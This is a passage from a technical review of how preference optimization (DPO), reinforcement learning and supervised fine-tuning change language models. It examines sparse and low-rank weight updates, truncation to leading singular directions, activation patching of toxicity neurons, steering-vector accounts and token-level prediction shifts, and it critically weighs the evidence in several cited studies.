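If most of the effect remains when training is restricted to a few directions or weights, a small update is enough for the task, but unrestricted training may still produce a large one. In the earlier example with two weights and a margin of $3w_1+w_2$, a run that freezes the second weight can reach a margin of 1 with the change $(1/3,0)$, although unrestricted gradient descent would normally change both weights. A failed restricted run is also hard to interpret, because the restriction can disrupt training even when a good solution exists within it.

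### Retraining only the weights that had changed

Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model with DPO and recorded which weights had changed. They then repeated the run from the same starting model, with the same data, settings and number of steps, but set the gradient to zero for the weights that had not changed in the first run. In the two final models, 94.0 per cent of the weights matched to within 0.00001. The restricted model averaged 41.9 per cent on five reasoning and knowledge tests, against 40.3 for the first model, and did at least as well on each. With PRIME, the reinforcement learning method, 90.5 per cent of the weights matched, and the restricted model scored 72.2 on a set of mathematics problems, against 69.8 for the unrestricted one.

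The weights that DPO leaves unchanged can therefore stay frozen without harm. The agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the frozen weights match automatically. In other DPO runs by the same group on the Tülu data, 63.3 per cent of weights were unchanged. If that was also true here, the 6 per cent that differed between the two models are about a sixth of the weights that were not frozen.

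Mukherjee and colleagues also report that all the weights match to within 0.0001, but almost any two models from this stage would match that closely. In the released Tülu 3 8B, DPO changed the weight vector by only 0.084 per cent of its length. If the typical (root-mean-square) weight is about 0.02, at most 3 per cent of the weights can have changed by more than 0.0001, so the pre-DPO model would match the trained one almost as well.

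The restricted DPO run had a lower training loss than the ordinary run. The ordinary run could have reached any solution available to the restricted run, so the difference must come from the path training took.

Mukherjee and colleagues chose the trainable weights by looking at a finished run, and they report no comparison with a random set of the same size. That comparison matters because random sparse sets of weights were enough for RLVR in work by Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, cited in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026). If the same holds for DPO, successful training does not depend on the particular weights that DPO happens to change.

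### DPO with one direction per matrix

LoRA restricts the rank of the update instead of the number of weights. *LoRTA* (Hounie, Kanatsoulis and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO with LoRA at ranks as low as one. It trained Llama 2 7B on preference pairs from the Orca dataset with $\beta=0.1$, adapting two attention matrices in each of the 32 layers, which takes 524,000 trainable parameters at rank one. The loss on held-out pairs fell from 0.69, where every DPO run starts, to 0.44. Larger ranks brought no improvement.

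The paper's own method, LoRTA, is far more restrictive. At rank one, all 64 matrices receive the same rank-one update, scaled by a separate factor for each matrix, so training adjusts only about 4,000 numbers. The held-out loss was 0.43. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 open-ended questions from 1 to 10, the LoRTA model scored 4.14 and the LoRA model 4.08.

These runs show that DPO can learn to separate preferred from dispreferred responses with a very small update. Hounie and colleagues did not compare either model with full fine-tuning under DPO, so it is unclear how much the restriction reduces quality. The held-out loss is a limited measure of quality because it falls whenever the model learns a consistent difference between the two kinds of response, including one of style.

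When the same group trained Llama 2 7B with SFT on the Alpaca instruction data, the loss kept falling as they added parameters. This contrast with DPO is suggestive, but the datasets differed and the two losses measure different things.

Hounie and colleagues also trained ordinary rank-eight LoRA adapters with DPO, then tried to compress them into a form that shares directions between attention heads. On average, the compressed matrices explained only 31 per cent of the variation in the originals. So DPO can succeed when restricted to a very compact form, but it did not produce one without that restriction.

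### Full fine-tuning and LoRA under other objectives

*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, has the most careful comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, though it covers SFT and reinforcement learning but not DPO. The researchers tried ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. In SFT on large instruction and reasoning datasets, high ranks matched full fine-tuning, but low ranks fell behind after a number of steps that depended on the rank.

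Thinking Machines explains the difference by how much information each method supplies. In its reinforcement learning runs, the reward for each answer carried roughly one bit of information. With about 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each, a run supplied about 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million trainable parameters, more than enough to store them. SFT supplies information with every token of the target response, so a large dataset can exceed the adapter's capacity.

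This argument applies only partly to DPO. A preference label also carries at most one bit, so 300,000 pairs supply at most 300,000 bits. But in reinforcement learning the model writes the answers itself, so the reward is the only new information. If another model wrote the responses in a DPO dataset, the trained model can also learn facts, wording and style from them. By this argument, a low rank should be enough for DPO on a model's own responses, but it may not be enough when the responses come from elsewhere.

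SFT can also succeed at rank one if the task is narrow. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used SFT on refusals to train three reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. Rank-one LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and preserved more of their reasoning ability. In the 14-billion-parameter model, higher ranks gave no better balance between safety and reasoning. Adapting only 16 middle layers was often enough.

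Full fine-tuning on the same refusals nevertheless produced updates with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers, so training used many directions for a task that needed only one per matrix. The result is also evidence against the idea that success at rank one is specific to preference losses or reinforcement learning.

Increasing an adapter's rank can make training fail. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on hard mathematics problems. Accuracy was 79.3 per cent at rank one, 73.1 at rank 64 and 4.7 at rank 128. A rank-128 adapter can represent every update that a rank-one adapter can, so the collapse came from the training process, not a lack of capacity. Updates in the collapsed adapters were concentrated in relatively few directions, so concentration alone is not a sign of efficient learning.

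### Why rank one still allows hundreds of directions

In most of these experiments, "a rank-one update" means one direction in each weight matrix, rather than one direction for the whole model. Qwen3-4B has 252 attention and feed-forward matrices, so a rank-one update to each gives 252 separate directions. Keeping the top eight directions in each matrix gives 2,016.

A rank-one update to each matrix can still produce a complicated change in behaviour. Updates to different matrices can respond to different input patterns, so one may act on requests for code and another on questions about health. Their effects also combine, because a change in an early layer alters the inputs to all later layers. LoRTA at rank one is an exception because it ties the directions in all the matrices together.

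### Keeping only the strongest direction

Truncation studies separate a finished update into singular directions and keep only the strongest. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) does this for models trained with GRPO, PPO and similar methods. It reports that the models recovered 99.17 per cent of their reasoning ability on average with only the strongest direction in each matrix. Models trained with SFT, or by imitating a stronger model, needed more directions.

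Cai and colleagues describe this as recovering over 99 per cent of the gain, but their main measure is relative accuracy, the truncated model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's. Suppose training raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent and the truncated model scores 79.2. Its relative accuracy is 99 per cent, but it keeps only 92 per cent of the gain. The untrained model would have a relative accuracy of 87.5 per cent.

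They also strengthened the direction they kept. After removing all the others, they multiplied what was left until it was as long as the original update:

$$\widehat{\Delta W}=\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\sigma_1}\,\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value, and $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the corresponding output and input patterns. The multiplier $\|\Delta W\|/\sigma_1$ is the square root of the stable rank. For a stable rank of 18, close to that of DeepSeekMath's GRPO update, the multiplier is about 4.2, so the truncated model moves more than four times as far along this direction as training moved it.

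When Cai and colleagues varied the multiplier, performance peaked at about 70 per cent of the full rescaling, or roughly three times the natural strength in this example. Their result shows that moving along the strongest direction is useful, but not that this direction, at the strength it had after training, produced the improvement.

Rescaling also complicates the comparison with SFT, whose updates were 10 to 100 times longer than those of reinforcement learning. Rescaling one direction per matrix to the full length of such an update could damage a model even if the direction itself is helpful.

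In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) applied the truncation during training. Every ten steps of GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle, they kept only the strongest direction in each matrix, then continued training. The model earned lower rewards on the training problems but scored nearly as well as ordinary GRPO on the test problems. Its score on a safety benchmark fell noticeably.

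To find out what the other directions do, they also truncated several released models once, after training, and tested abilities outside mathematics.

| Qwen2.5 7B model | Following instructions | General knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 78.7 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| After RLVR | 78.2 | 74.3 | 77.4 |
| After RLVR, strongest direction only, rescaled | 74.6 | 71.2 | 73.2 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the discarded directions maintain these abilities. But the truncated model scores below the instruct model, which was apparently its starting point and contains none of the RLVR update. Removing the whole update would only return the model to that starting point, so the remaining direction must do some harm. Either the discarded directions normally offset this harm, or the rescaling caused it. Testing the same direction without rescaling would help separate the two explanations.

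### GRPO and SFT with the same starting model and similar gains

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Domain Gap*, measured the share of the gain and did not rescale, which avoids both problems. They trained Qwen3-4B on the same 19,000 mathematics problems with SFT and with GRPO. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 30.0 per cent to 43.6 with SFT and 43.7 with GRPO. They then kept or removed the leading directions in each of the 252 matrices.

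| Leading directions kept or removed | GRPO gain when kept (%) | SFT gain when kept (%) | GRPO gain when removed (%) | SFT gain when removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 31.0 | −0.2 | 81.0 | 94.6 |
| Top 8 | 83.1 | 27.4 | 70.3 | 77.0 |
| Top 32 | 89.5 | 45.5 | 54.8 | 78.8 |
| Enough for 25% of squared size | 87.6 | 105.9 | 42.7 | 59.0 |
| Enough for 50% of squared size | 98.3 | 111.4 | 25.5 | 50.8 |

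At a matched rank of eight, GRPO keeps about 11 of its 14 points and SFT keeps about 4. This is good evidence that GRPO concentrated more of its gain in a few directions per matrix. The strongest direction alone keeps 31 per cent, far less than the near-complete recovery that Cai and colleagues report with rescaling.

The contrast with SFT disappears when both truncated updates keep the same share of their original squared size. The top eight directions hold 18.5 per cent of GRPO's squared size but only 3.5 per cent of SFT's. When each update keeps a quarter of its squared size, SFT recovers slightly more than its full gain and GRPO recovers 88 per cent. SFT's update can therefore be compressed too, though its useful part is spread over more directions. The rank-eight SFT update may have been too weak, and rescaling it could have tested this.

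Keeping only the top eight GRPO directions retains 83 per cent of the gain, but removing them still leaves 70 per cent. The top directions are nearly sufficient on their own, but the weaker ones can supply much of the same improvement without them.

Jiang and colleagues note that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective, because GRPO trained on the model's own answers, SFT trained on a larger model's, and the optimization settings differed. Any of these differences could explain the greater concentration.

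### Truncating a DPO update gives a different result

Zhang and colleagues ran the corresponding test on DPO. They trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on synthetic problems that a program can check. One run used mostly short, direct problems, and another used more multi-step ones. They split each adapter into its top 16 directions and the other 48, again without rescaling. The table shows accuracy on problems like those in training and on less familiar ones.

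| Part of the DPO update used | Direct run, familiar (%) | Direct run, unfamiliar (%) | Multi-step run, familiar (%) | Multi-step run, unfamiliar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 8.6 | 16.1 | 8.6 |
| All | 22.6 | 6.3 | 21.0 | 1.3 |
| Top 16 directions | 0.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 17.5 |
| Other 48 directions | 15.7 | 8.9 | 15.9 | 8.3 |

Used alone, the top 16 directions change the model's behaviour a great deal, but they leave it far worse on familiar problems than before training. The other 48 do almost nothing alone, yet adding them to the top 16 restores the full gain. By contrast, the top directions retained most of the improvement from GRPO in Jiang and colleagues' study.

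Scoring may exaggerate the fall. An answer counts only if it follows a fixed marker and matches exactly, so a model that stopped using the marker would score near zero even if it could still solve the problems.

The weaker directions also seem to depend on the strong ones learned in the same run. When Zhang and colleagues combined the top directions from one run with the weak ones from the other, the mixture behaved much like the top directions alone and did not recover the gain.

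They also applied the restriction during training, keeping only the top 16 directions in each matrix after every step. Accuracy on familiar problems rose from 13.9 per cent to 16.3 in the direct run and 19.8 in the multi-step run, while unrestricted DPO reached 27.8 and 32.5. This suggests that 16 directions per matrix were not enough to match unrestricted DPO, but rewriting the adapter at every step may itself have disturbed the optimizer. An ordinary rank-16 LoRA run would be a cleaner test.

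Deleting the top 16 directions after every step gave exactly the starting model's average scores on all three groups of problems. This may have erased nearly everything the adapter learned before it could build up. If so, the run doesn't show that learning is impossible in the weaker directions.

### Easy tasks and capable models

The main objection to these studies is that a model that can already nearly do a task needs little change, whatever the training objective. If so, a small update is enough because of the model and the task, not because of DPO or reinforcement learning.

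Rank-one SFT on refusals fits this objection well, since refusing is a simple behaviour and earlier work had linked it to a single activation direction. Results for different base models fit it too. In Kazakov and Javat's experiments, the best LoRA accuracy was 79.3 per cent for Qwen3 8B but only 2.7 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.3 per cent for Apertus 8B. An adapter that is not limited to low-rank updates reached 84.0, 3.9 and 3.5 per cent, so the low-rank limit does not explain the low accuracy of the two weaker models. Rank-one training did work for Llama 3.1 8B on the easier problems that Thinking Machines used.

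The effect of DPO also depends on the starting model. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) reports DPO runs at rank 16 on pairs that favour harmless responses. A reward model's harmlessness score rose from 1.3 to 3.5 for Mistral-7B-Instruct but fell from 1.3 to −3.7 for the pretrained Mistral-7B. SFT at rank 64 on the same data raised both models' scores. Without a full fine-tuning run, we cannot tell whether a higher rank would have prevented the pretrained model's drop under DPO.

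Still, the ease of the task cannot fully explain how many directions training needs. Jiang and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same problems with GRPO and with SFT. The gains were almost equal, but GRPO needed fewer directions. There is no equally close comparison for DPO. The rank-one successes come from one model and one preference dataset, and Zhang and colleagues' truncated adapters failed on the problems DPO had trained them to solve.

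## What changes in the model's internal activations

Deleting directions from a weight update shows which parts of it a model needs, but not what the update does while the model processes text. Researchers study that by comparing activations before and after training. They have described DPO's effect in two ways that seem to conflict, as a slight shift in nearly all of a model's neurons and as a shift along a single direction.

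The residual stream is the list of numbers that a model holds for each token position, which every layer reads and adds to. An MLP neuron computes one number, its activation, from the residual stream. It then multiplies a fixed vector, its value vector, by that number and adds the result back to the stream. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one model into another and measure how much of a behaviour this transfers.

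### A small offset that avoids toxic regions

The debate began with a study of toxic language in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses a single direction in the model's activations, to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. It did so with 94 per cent accuracy. Neurons whose value vectors pointed the same way as the probe promoted insults and swear words. DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations cut the model's average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208.

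The toxic value vectors hardly changed. Each had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old version, as did every other parameter. But the residual stream reaching the toxic vectors' neurons had shifted, so those neurons fired less. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset and trace it to tiny changes in many value vectors in earlier layers.

Most of those changes pointed opposite to the offset but contributed to it, because an inactive neuron in GPT-2 often has a slightly negative activation, which flips the sign of whatever the neuron adds. If the activation is −0.05 and the value vector changes by $(-1,0)$, the residual stream moves by $(0.05,0)$.

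Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty keeps each weight from moving far. But the penalty does not act on the weights directly, and a low learning rate would also produce small changes everywhere.

Their training data also made a simple result more likely. They generated the toxic response in each pair by pushing GPT-2's activations towards the probe's toxic direction, so the two responses differed along one known direction. Ordinary preference pairs don't necessarily differ in this way.

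### Toxic neurons account for a small share

If DPO worked mainly by quieting a few toxic neurons, copying those neurons' post-DPO activations into the original model should reproduce most of the effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* with four models, using the same 24,576 training pairs for each. They set chosen neurons in each original model to their average post-DPO activations and scored the text the model generated.

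| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 neurons closest to the toxicity probe accounted for 24 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5 per cent in Mistral and about 3 per cent in Llama and Gemma. Patching four larger groups of neurons came close to DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma and exceeded it in GPT-2 and Mistral.

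Yang and colleagues' four groups together contain every neuron whose contribution to the toxic direction fell during DPO, which is 52 to 58 per cent of all neurons. The groups differ in whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before training. The result therefore shows that patching about half the neurons, chosen because their contribution fell, is enough to reproduce DPO's effect. The other neurons' contributions rose and partly cancelled it, which probably explains why patching could outperform DPO.

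The shares also depend on the order of patching. In Llama, patching the first group, about 61,000 neurons with toxic value vectors and positive activations, produced only 3 per cent of DPO's effect, no more than patching the 256 toxic neurons did. Adding the other groups one at a time raised the total to 12, 41 and 85 per cent. The last group added the most, but it might have added little if patched first. Likewise, the toxic neurons' 3 per cent is their effect with all other neurons unchanged, and it might be larger once other neurons have shifted.

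Even so, there is good evidence that DPO does not reduce toxicity through only a handful of toxic neurons, because the result holds in four models from different developers. The result does not show how evenly the effect is spread over the other neurons. When neurons are ranked by how much their toxic contribution falls, most of those at the top come from the first group in every model except Llama. Patching neurons in that order until toxicity matched the DPO model's would show how many are needed to reproduce the effect.

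Yang and colleagues also tested their account by imitating DPO without training. They changed the activations of 55 per cent of the neurons by 1 per cent each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. This lowered Llama's toxicity score to 0.241, the same as DPO's, and lowered the other three models' scores below DPO's. Accuracy on Wikipedia text dropped somewhat. Llama's word-overlap score, for example, fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

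### The argument for a single steering vector

*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that DPO adds nearly the same vector to the model's final state on every prompt. Adding a fixed vector to a model's activations is called steering, so on this account DPO amounts to learning one steering vector.

The argument starts from a single token. Let $h$ be the model's final internal state after a prompt, and let $e_y$ be the output vector of token $y$. The token's score is the inner product $\langle h,e_y\rangle$, and its log-probability is that score minus a normalizing term:

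$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\langle h,e_y\rangle-\log\sum_{w}e^{\langle h,e_w\rangle}$$

The normalizing term runs over the whole vocabulary and is the same for both candidate tokens. It therefore cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other:

$$\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi(y^-\mid x)=\langle h,\;e_{y^+}-e_{y^-}\rangle$$

The gradient of this gap with respect to $h$ is $e_{y^+}-e_{y^-}$. Suppose the preferred token "Sorry" has the output vector $(2,1)$ and the dispreferred token "Sure" has $(0,1)$. The gap then grows fastest when $h$ moves along $(2,0)$, whatever the prompt. The DPO loss multiplies this gradient by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, which changes its size but not its direction.

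The argument so far is exact, but it covers only one pair of tokens. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) points out that it gives no common direction when the token pair varies from example to example. Suppose that in another training example the preferred token is "Paris", with output vector $(1,3)$, and the rejected token is "London", with $(1,1)$. The direction for this pair is $(0,2)$, which is at right angles to the first. The average of four such directions, all of equal length and at right angles to each other, would have a cosine of only 0.5 with each.

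Longer responses add a further difficulty because the model's state $h$ differs between the two responses once they diverge. The normalizing terms then no longer cancel, and every later position contributes its own directions. Training also changes $h$ only indirectly, through weights that all prompts share.

We therefore have to check trained models for a common direction, because the loss does not guarantee one. Raina and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO on two collections of general conversations, OASST1 and Anthropic's HH, and recorded the final-layer state for each held-out prompt before and after training. They then averaged the shifts and measured the cosine similarity between each prompt's shift and this average. Most values fell between 0.92 and 0.96.

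Squaring a cosine gives the share of a shift's squared length that lies along the common direction, here 85 to 92 per cent. Raina and colleagues report that the second-largest singular value of the shifts was typically less than a tenth of the largest, so the second direction accounts for less than 1 per cent as much squared length as the first. If both figures are right, the remaining 8 to 15 per cent must be spread over at least roughly ten to twenty other directions.

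Subtracting the average vector from the trained model's states nearly restored the original behaviour. This result adds little evidence beyond the cosines. The model's next-token probabilities depend only on its final state, so removing a vector that makes up most of the shift will bring them close to their old values.

Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model how to behave and not what to believe. Measurements at the final layer cannot settle that, because any change in behaviour has to appear there, even if it starts in earlier layers. They also report no SFT model for comparison, so a shared direction could be common to many kinds of fine-tuning. They measure one state per prompt, presumably just before the response begins. Chat prompts all end in much the same way, so shifts there may be more alike than shifts in the middle of an answer.

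### One vector is not enough for mixed preferences

A more demanding test is to add a single vector to a model's activations, without further training, and measure how much the preference loss falls. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Anatomy of Alignment* with Gemma-2-2B-it, using the SimPO loss on UltraFeedback pairs, which cover many kinds of request. They took the average difference between the model's activations on preferred and dispreferred responses and added it at every token position in layer 12.

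At its best strength, the single vector lowered the loss from 6.99 to 5.39, a third of the reduction from full fine-tuning, which reached 2.19. A small trained adapter at the same layer, which could apply a different shift to each token, reached 2.58. The vector was an average difference, and one trained directly on the loss might do better, but it would have a large gap to close.

The same group looked for a direction that separates preferred from dispreferred responses. Their best linear probe was right 54.75 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, though they trained it on only 800 examples, which may be too few. By contrast, Yang and colleagues' toxicity probes, trained on hundreds of thousands of comments, exceeded 91 per cent accuracy in all four models. Toxicity is close to a single linear property of the activations, but whether a response is preferred in a mixed dataset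 apparently is not.

A single vector can steer a model well when the preference is narrow. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used a DPO-style loss to train one vector that steered a model towards one kind of response when added and towards the opposite kind when subtracted.

Jafari and colleagues trained low-rank adapters with DPO on many concepts at once, then compared the average shift for each of 150 concepts with a simple steering vector for the same concept. In six models, the shift and the vector agreed best for changes that affect the whole response, such as its language or format, and less for ways of framing an argument or developing a discussion. Low agreement rules out only that steering vector, so another fixed vector might fit better. But the pattern suggests that the form of the shift depends on what the preference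 data reward, even when the loss is always DPO.

### Is the change confined to the middle layers?

Changes in activations can also be concentrated in certain layers. *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) used 80 preference pairs from Anthropic's data to patch activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into the base model, one layer at a time. It measured how much each patch changed the log-probability gap between the preferred and dispreferred responses. The effect peaked in the middle of the 16 layers, and early and late layers contributed little.

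Chaudhury then kept only the four strongest directions of the tuned model's activations at one middle layer. The average effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations, and he concludes that preference tuning is localized and low-rank.

There are several reasons to doubt this as a result about DPO:

- The Instruct model differs from the base model by SFT and every other post-training stage, so the comparison does not isolate preference optimization.
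- The four directions come from the tuned activations themselves, not from the difference between the two models. Activations may have a few dominant directions before any tuning.
- Chaudhury gives the four directions' share of the variance as about 15 per cent in one place and 0.986 in another.
- Patching in the reverse direction, from the base model into the tuned one, changed little. If the preference signal had to pass through one middle layer, this should have removed it.

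Chaudhury fitted a lasso regression in which only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient. This is weak support for the result, because the lasso's L1 penalty tends to pick one predictor from a group of similar ones, and shifts in neighbouring layers are likely to be similar. The coefficient was also negative (−0.18), meaning that larger shifts at layer 8 went with smaller gains.

Better support for the middle layers comes from attempts to steer there. Ferrao and colleagues trained adapters at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of Gemma-2-2B-it, and layer 12 gave the lowest loss. *Neural steering vectors* also found intermediate layers the most effective. These results identify good places to intervene, which need not be where ordinary training makes its changes. Yang and colleagues found that the reduction in toxicity grew towards the later layers, and Raina and colleagues saw the strongest single direction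 in layers 22 to 30. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, a small change in the middle can grow into a large one near the end, so the two sets of findings are compatible. (Yang and colleagues note that their probe came from the final layer, which could exaggerate the trend.)

### Style features and alignment features

Counting directions does not show what they represent. To find out what preference training rewards, Ferrao and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which express each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction, and a language model had labelled it by the text that activates it. The adapter described above strengthened or weakened these features while the rest of the model stayed frozen.

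Ferrao and colleagues' method adjusted an average of 95 of about 65,000 features per token in the 2B model, and 58 of about 16,000 in the 9B model. They added an L1 penalty to produce this sparsity, so it is not evidence about preference losses.

One study sorted the features into style features, such as punctuation and lists, and alignment features, such as honesty and harm. It then switched off the adapter's changes to each group.

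| SimPO loss (lower is better) | Gemma-2-2B-it | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment changes switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style changes switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both switched off | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| New adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

In the 2B model, switching off the style changes removed 58 per cent of the improvement, while switching off the alignment changes removed 1 per cent. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that preference training rewards polished presentation as a proxy for quality. The 9B results support this less strongly, with losses of 21 and 6 per cent. More than half of the improvement remained with both kinds of change switched off, so features in neither category accounted for most of it. A 9B adapter trained from the start without style features still achieved 96 per cent of the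 improvement.

The adapter may also be a poor guide to ordinary preference training. Its loss was about as low as that of full fine-tuning, but the text it produced was often incoherent. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, the 9B model's win rate fell from 34.7 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 75.7 per cent to zero. After full SimPO training, the mathematics score was 77.8 per cent. Forcing all the change through one layer may have led the adapter to make extreme formatting changes that normal training would not. The labels matter as well, because a reward model had rated the responses in this version of UltraFeedback, and any bias it had towards tidy formatting would be in the data before training began.

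### How many small shifts can form one direction

A change spread over most neurons can also be a change along one direction in the residual stream. The neurons' outputs are added together there, and their sum can have a clear direction even when the individual outputs do not.

Suppose 10,000 neurons each change what they add to the stream. Each change has a component of 0.001 along some direction $d$ and a component of 0.02 in a random direction at right angles to $d$. Taken alone, a neuron's change has a cosine of only 0.05 with $d$, so nobody inspecting it would connect it with $d$. But the components along $d$ all have the same sign and add up to $10{,}000\times0.001=10$. The random components mostly cancel, and their total length grows only with the square root of the number of neurons, to about $0.02\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=2$. The cosine between the total shift and $d$ is

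$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2+2^2}}=0.98$$

Patching any 256 of these neurons would reproduce 2.6 per cent of the shift along $d$. A researcher looking for neurons responsible for the shift would find none, even though a single direction dominates the change in the residual stream.

Almost half of the real neurons that Yang and colleagues measured moved the wrong way. Their editing experiment still shows that the mechanism works in real models, because changing half the neurons by 1 per cent was enough to match DPO. In GPT-2 Medium, Lee and colleagues found that tiny changes in many value vectors moved the residual stream consistently in one direction. The same reasoning applies to weights, so a direction in activations does not require a sparse or low-rank weight update.

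This reconciles the toxicity studies with the steering-vector account, but that account still conflicts with the UltraFeedback results, where one vector achieved only a third of the loss reduction. Differences in data, layer and loss could each explain the conflict. Running Raina and colleagues' measurement on a model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, at several layers and at positions throughout the response, would narrow the possible explanations.

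### One direction, how many behaviours?

Suppose that DPO did shift the final state along a single direction $d$, by an amount $\alpha(x)$ that depends on the prompt. The score of every token $y$ would then change by

$$\alpha(x)\,\langle d,e_y\rangle$$

If the activation shifts by $\alpha(x)d$, with $d=(1,0)$ and $\alpha(x)=0.5$, the score of a token with output vector $(2,1)$ rises by 1 and that of a token with $(-1,3)$ falls by 0.5. The score stays the same only for tokens whose vectors are at right angles to $d$, such as $(0,2)$. A shift along one direction therefore changes the scores of nearly the whole vocabulary. Its visible effect depends on which tokens were already likely, so the same shift could alter the tone of one answer and the content of another.

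How many prompts are affected depends on $\alpha(x)$, which a cosine does not measure. Shifts of length 0.01 and length 10 along $d$ both have a cosine of 1 with $d$. Raina and colleagues would have found the same values whether the shift was equally strong on every prompt or a hundred times stronger on a few. The toxicity studies don't show how many everyday requests are affected either, because they measured activations only on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

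A single direction can reflect dozens of unrelated preferences. *The Value Axis* (2026) examines a direction that seems to encode whether a model is on the right track. It reports using DPO to train 50 copies of a model, each to prefer a different word. In 44 copies, the preferred word scored highest along this direction more often after training, and the average rise across all 50 was 15.2 percentage points. However, the direction may reflect preferences without influencing choices, since strengthening it on an option in the user's prompt did not make the model choose that option more often.

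One behaviour can involve several directions. Yang and colleagues split GPT-2's toxic value vectors into their three strongest directions and found that each promoted different toxic words. During DPO, many neurons reduced toxicity along one direction while increasing it along another.

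## Comparing outputs token by token

A shift in a model's final internal state changes the score of nearly every token in the vocabulary, but most of those changes may be too small to affect what the model writes. Researchers look for the positions where training matters by giving the original and trained models the same text and comparing their predictions for each next token.

### One text, two models

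Suppose a trained model refuses one request and answers another that asks about the capital of Australia. The original model then processes the same two responses and assigns its own probability to each token. In this invented example, the KL divergence at each position treats all tokens other than the one in the response as a single alternative.

| Response | Token | Probability, original model | Probability, trained model | KL divergence | Rank in original model |
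|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | I | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.65 | 6 |
| Refusal | cannot | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.34 | 2 |
| Refusal | help | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Refusal | with | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.003 | 1 |
| Refusal | that | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Answer | Sure | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.14 | 5 |
| Answer | ! | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Answer | It | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Answer | is | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.003 | 1 |
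| Answer | Canberra | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.005 | 1 |

The first two tokens account for 99 per cent of the divergence in the refusal and 98 per cent in the answer. After "I cannot", the original model also assigns high probability to something like "help with that". But the two models would behave very differently when generating their own responses. Multiplying the token probabilities gives this refusal a 0.4 per cent chance in the original model and a 46 per cent chance in the trained one.

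The choice of text affects what the comparison measures. Text written by the trained model shows where the original model would have to change to write the same thing. Text from elsewhere, such as a harmful answer that the trained model would never begin, shows how the two models differ in situations that the trained model rarely reaches on its own.

### Few tokens, mostly stylistic

The claim that alignment changes few tokens, and mostly stylistic ones, comes from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023). They generated responses from an aligned model, always choosing the most likely token, and looked up each token's rank in the pretrained model's predictions. A position is "unshifted" if the pretrained model also ranks the token first, "marginal" if it ranks it second or third, and "shifted" otherwise.

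When Llama 2 7B was compared with its chat version on 1,000 examples, 77.7 per cent of positions were unshifted and another 14.5 per cent were marginal. Across three pairs of models, the reported share of shifted positions was 5 to 7 per cent. Words such as "However", "cannot" and "Here" often appeared at shifted positions, while names and facts mostly appeared at unshifted ones. The models also differed less later in a response.

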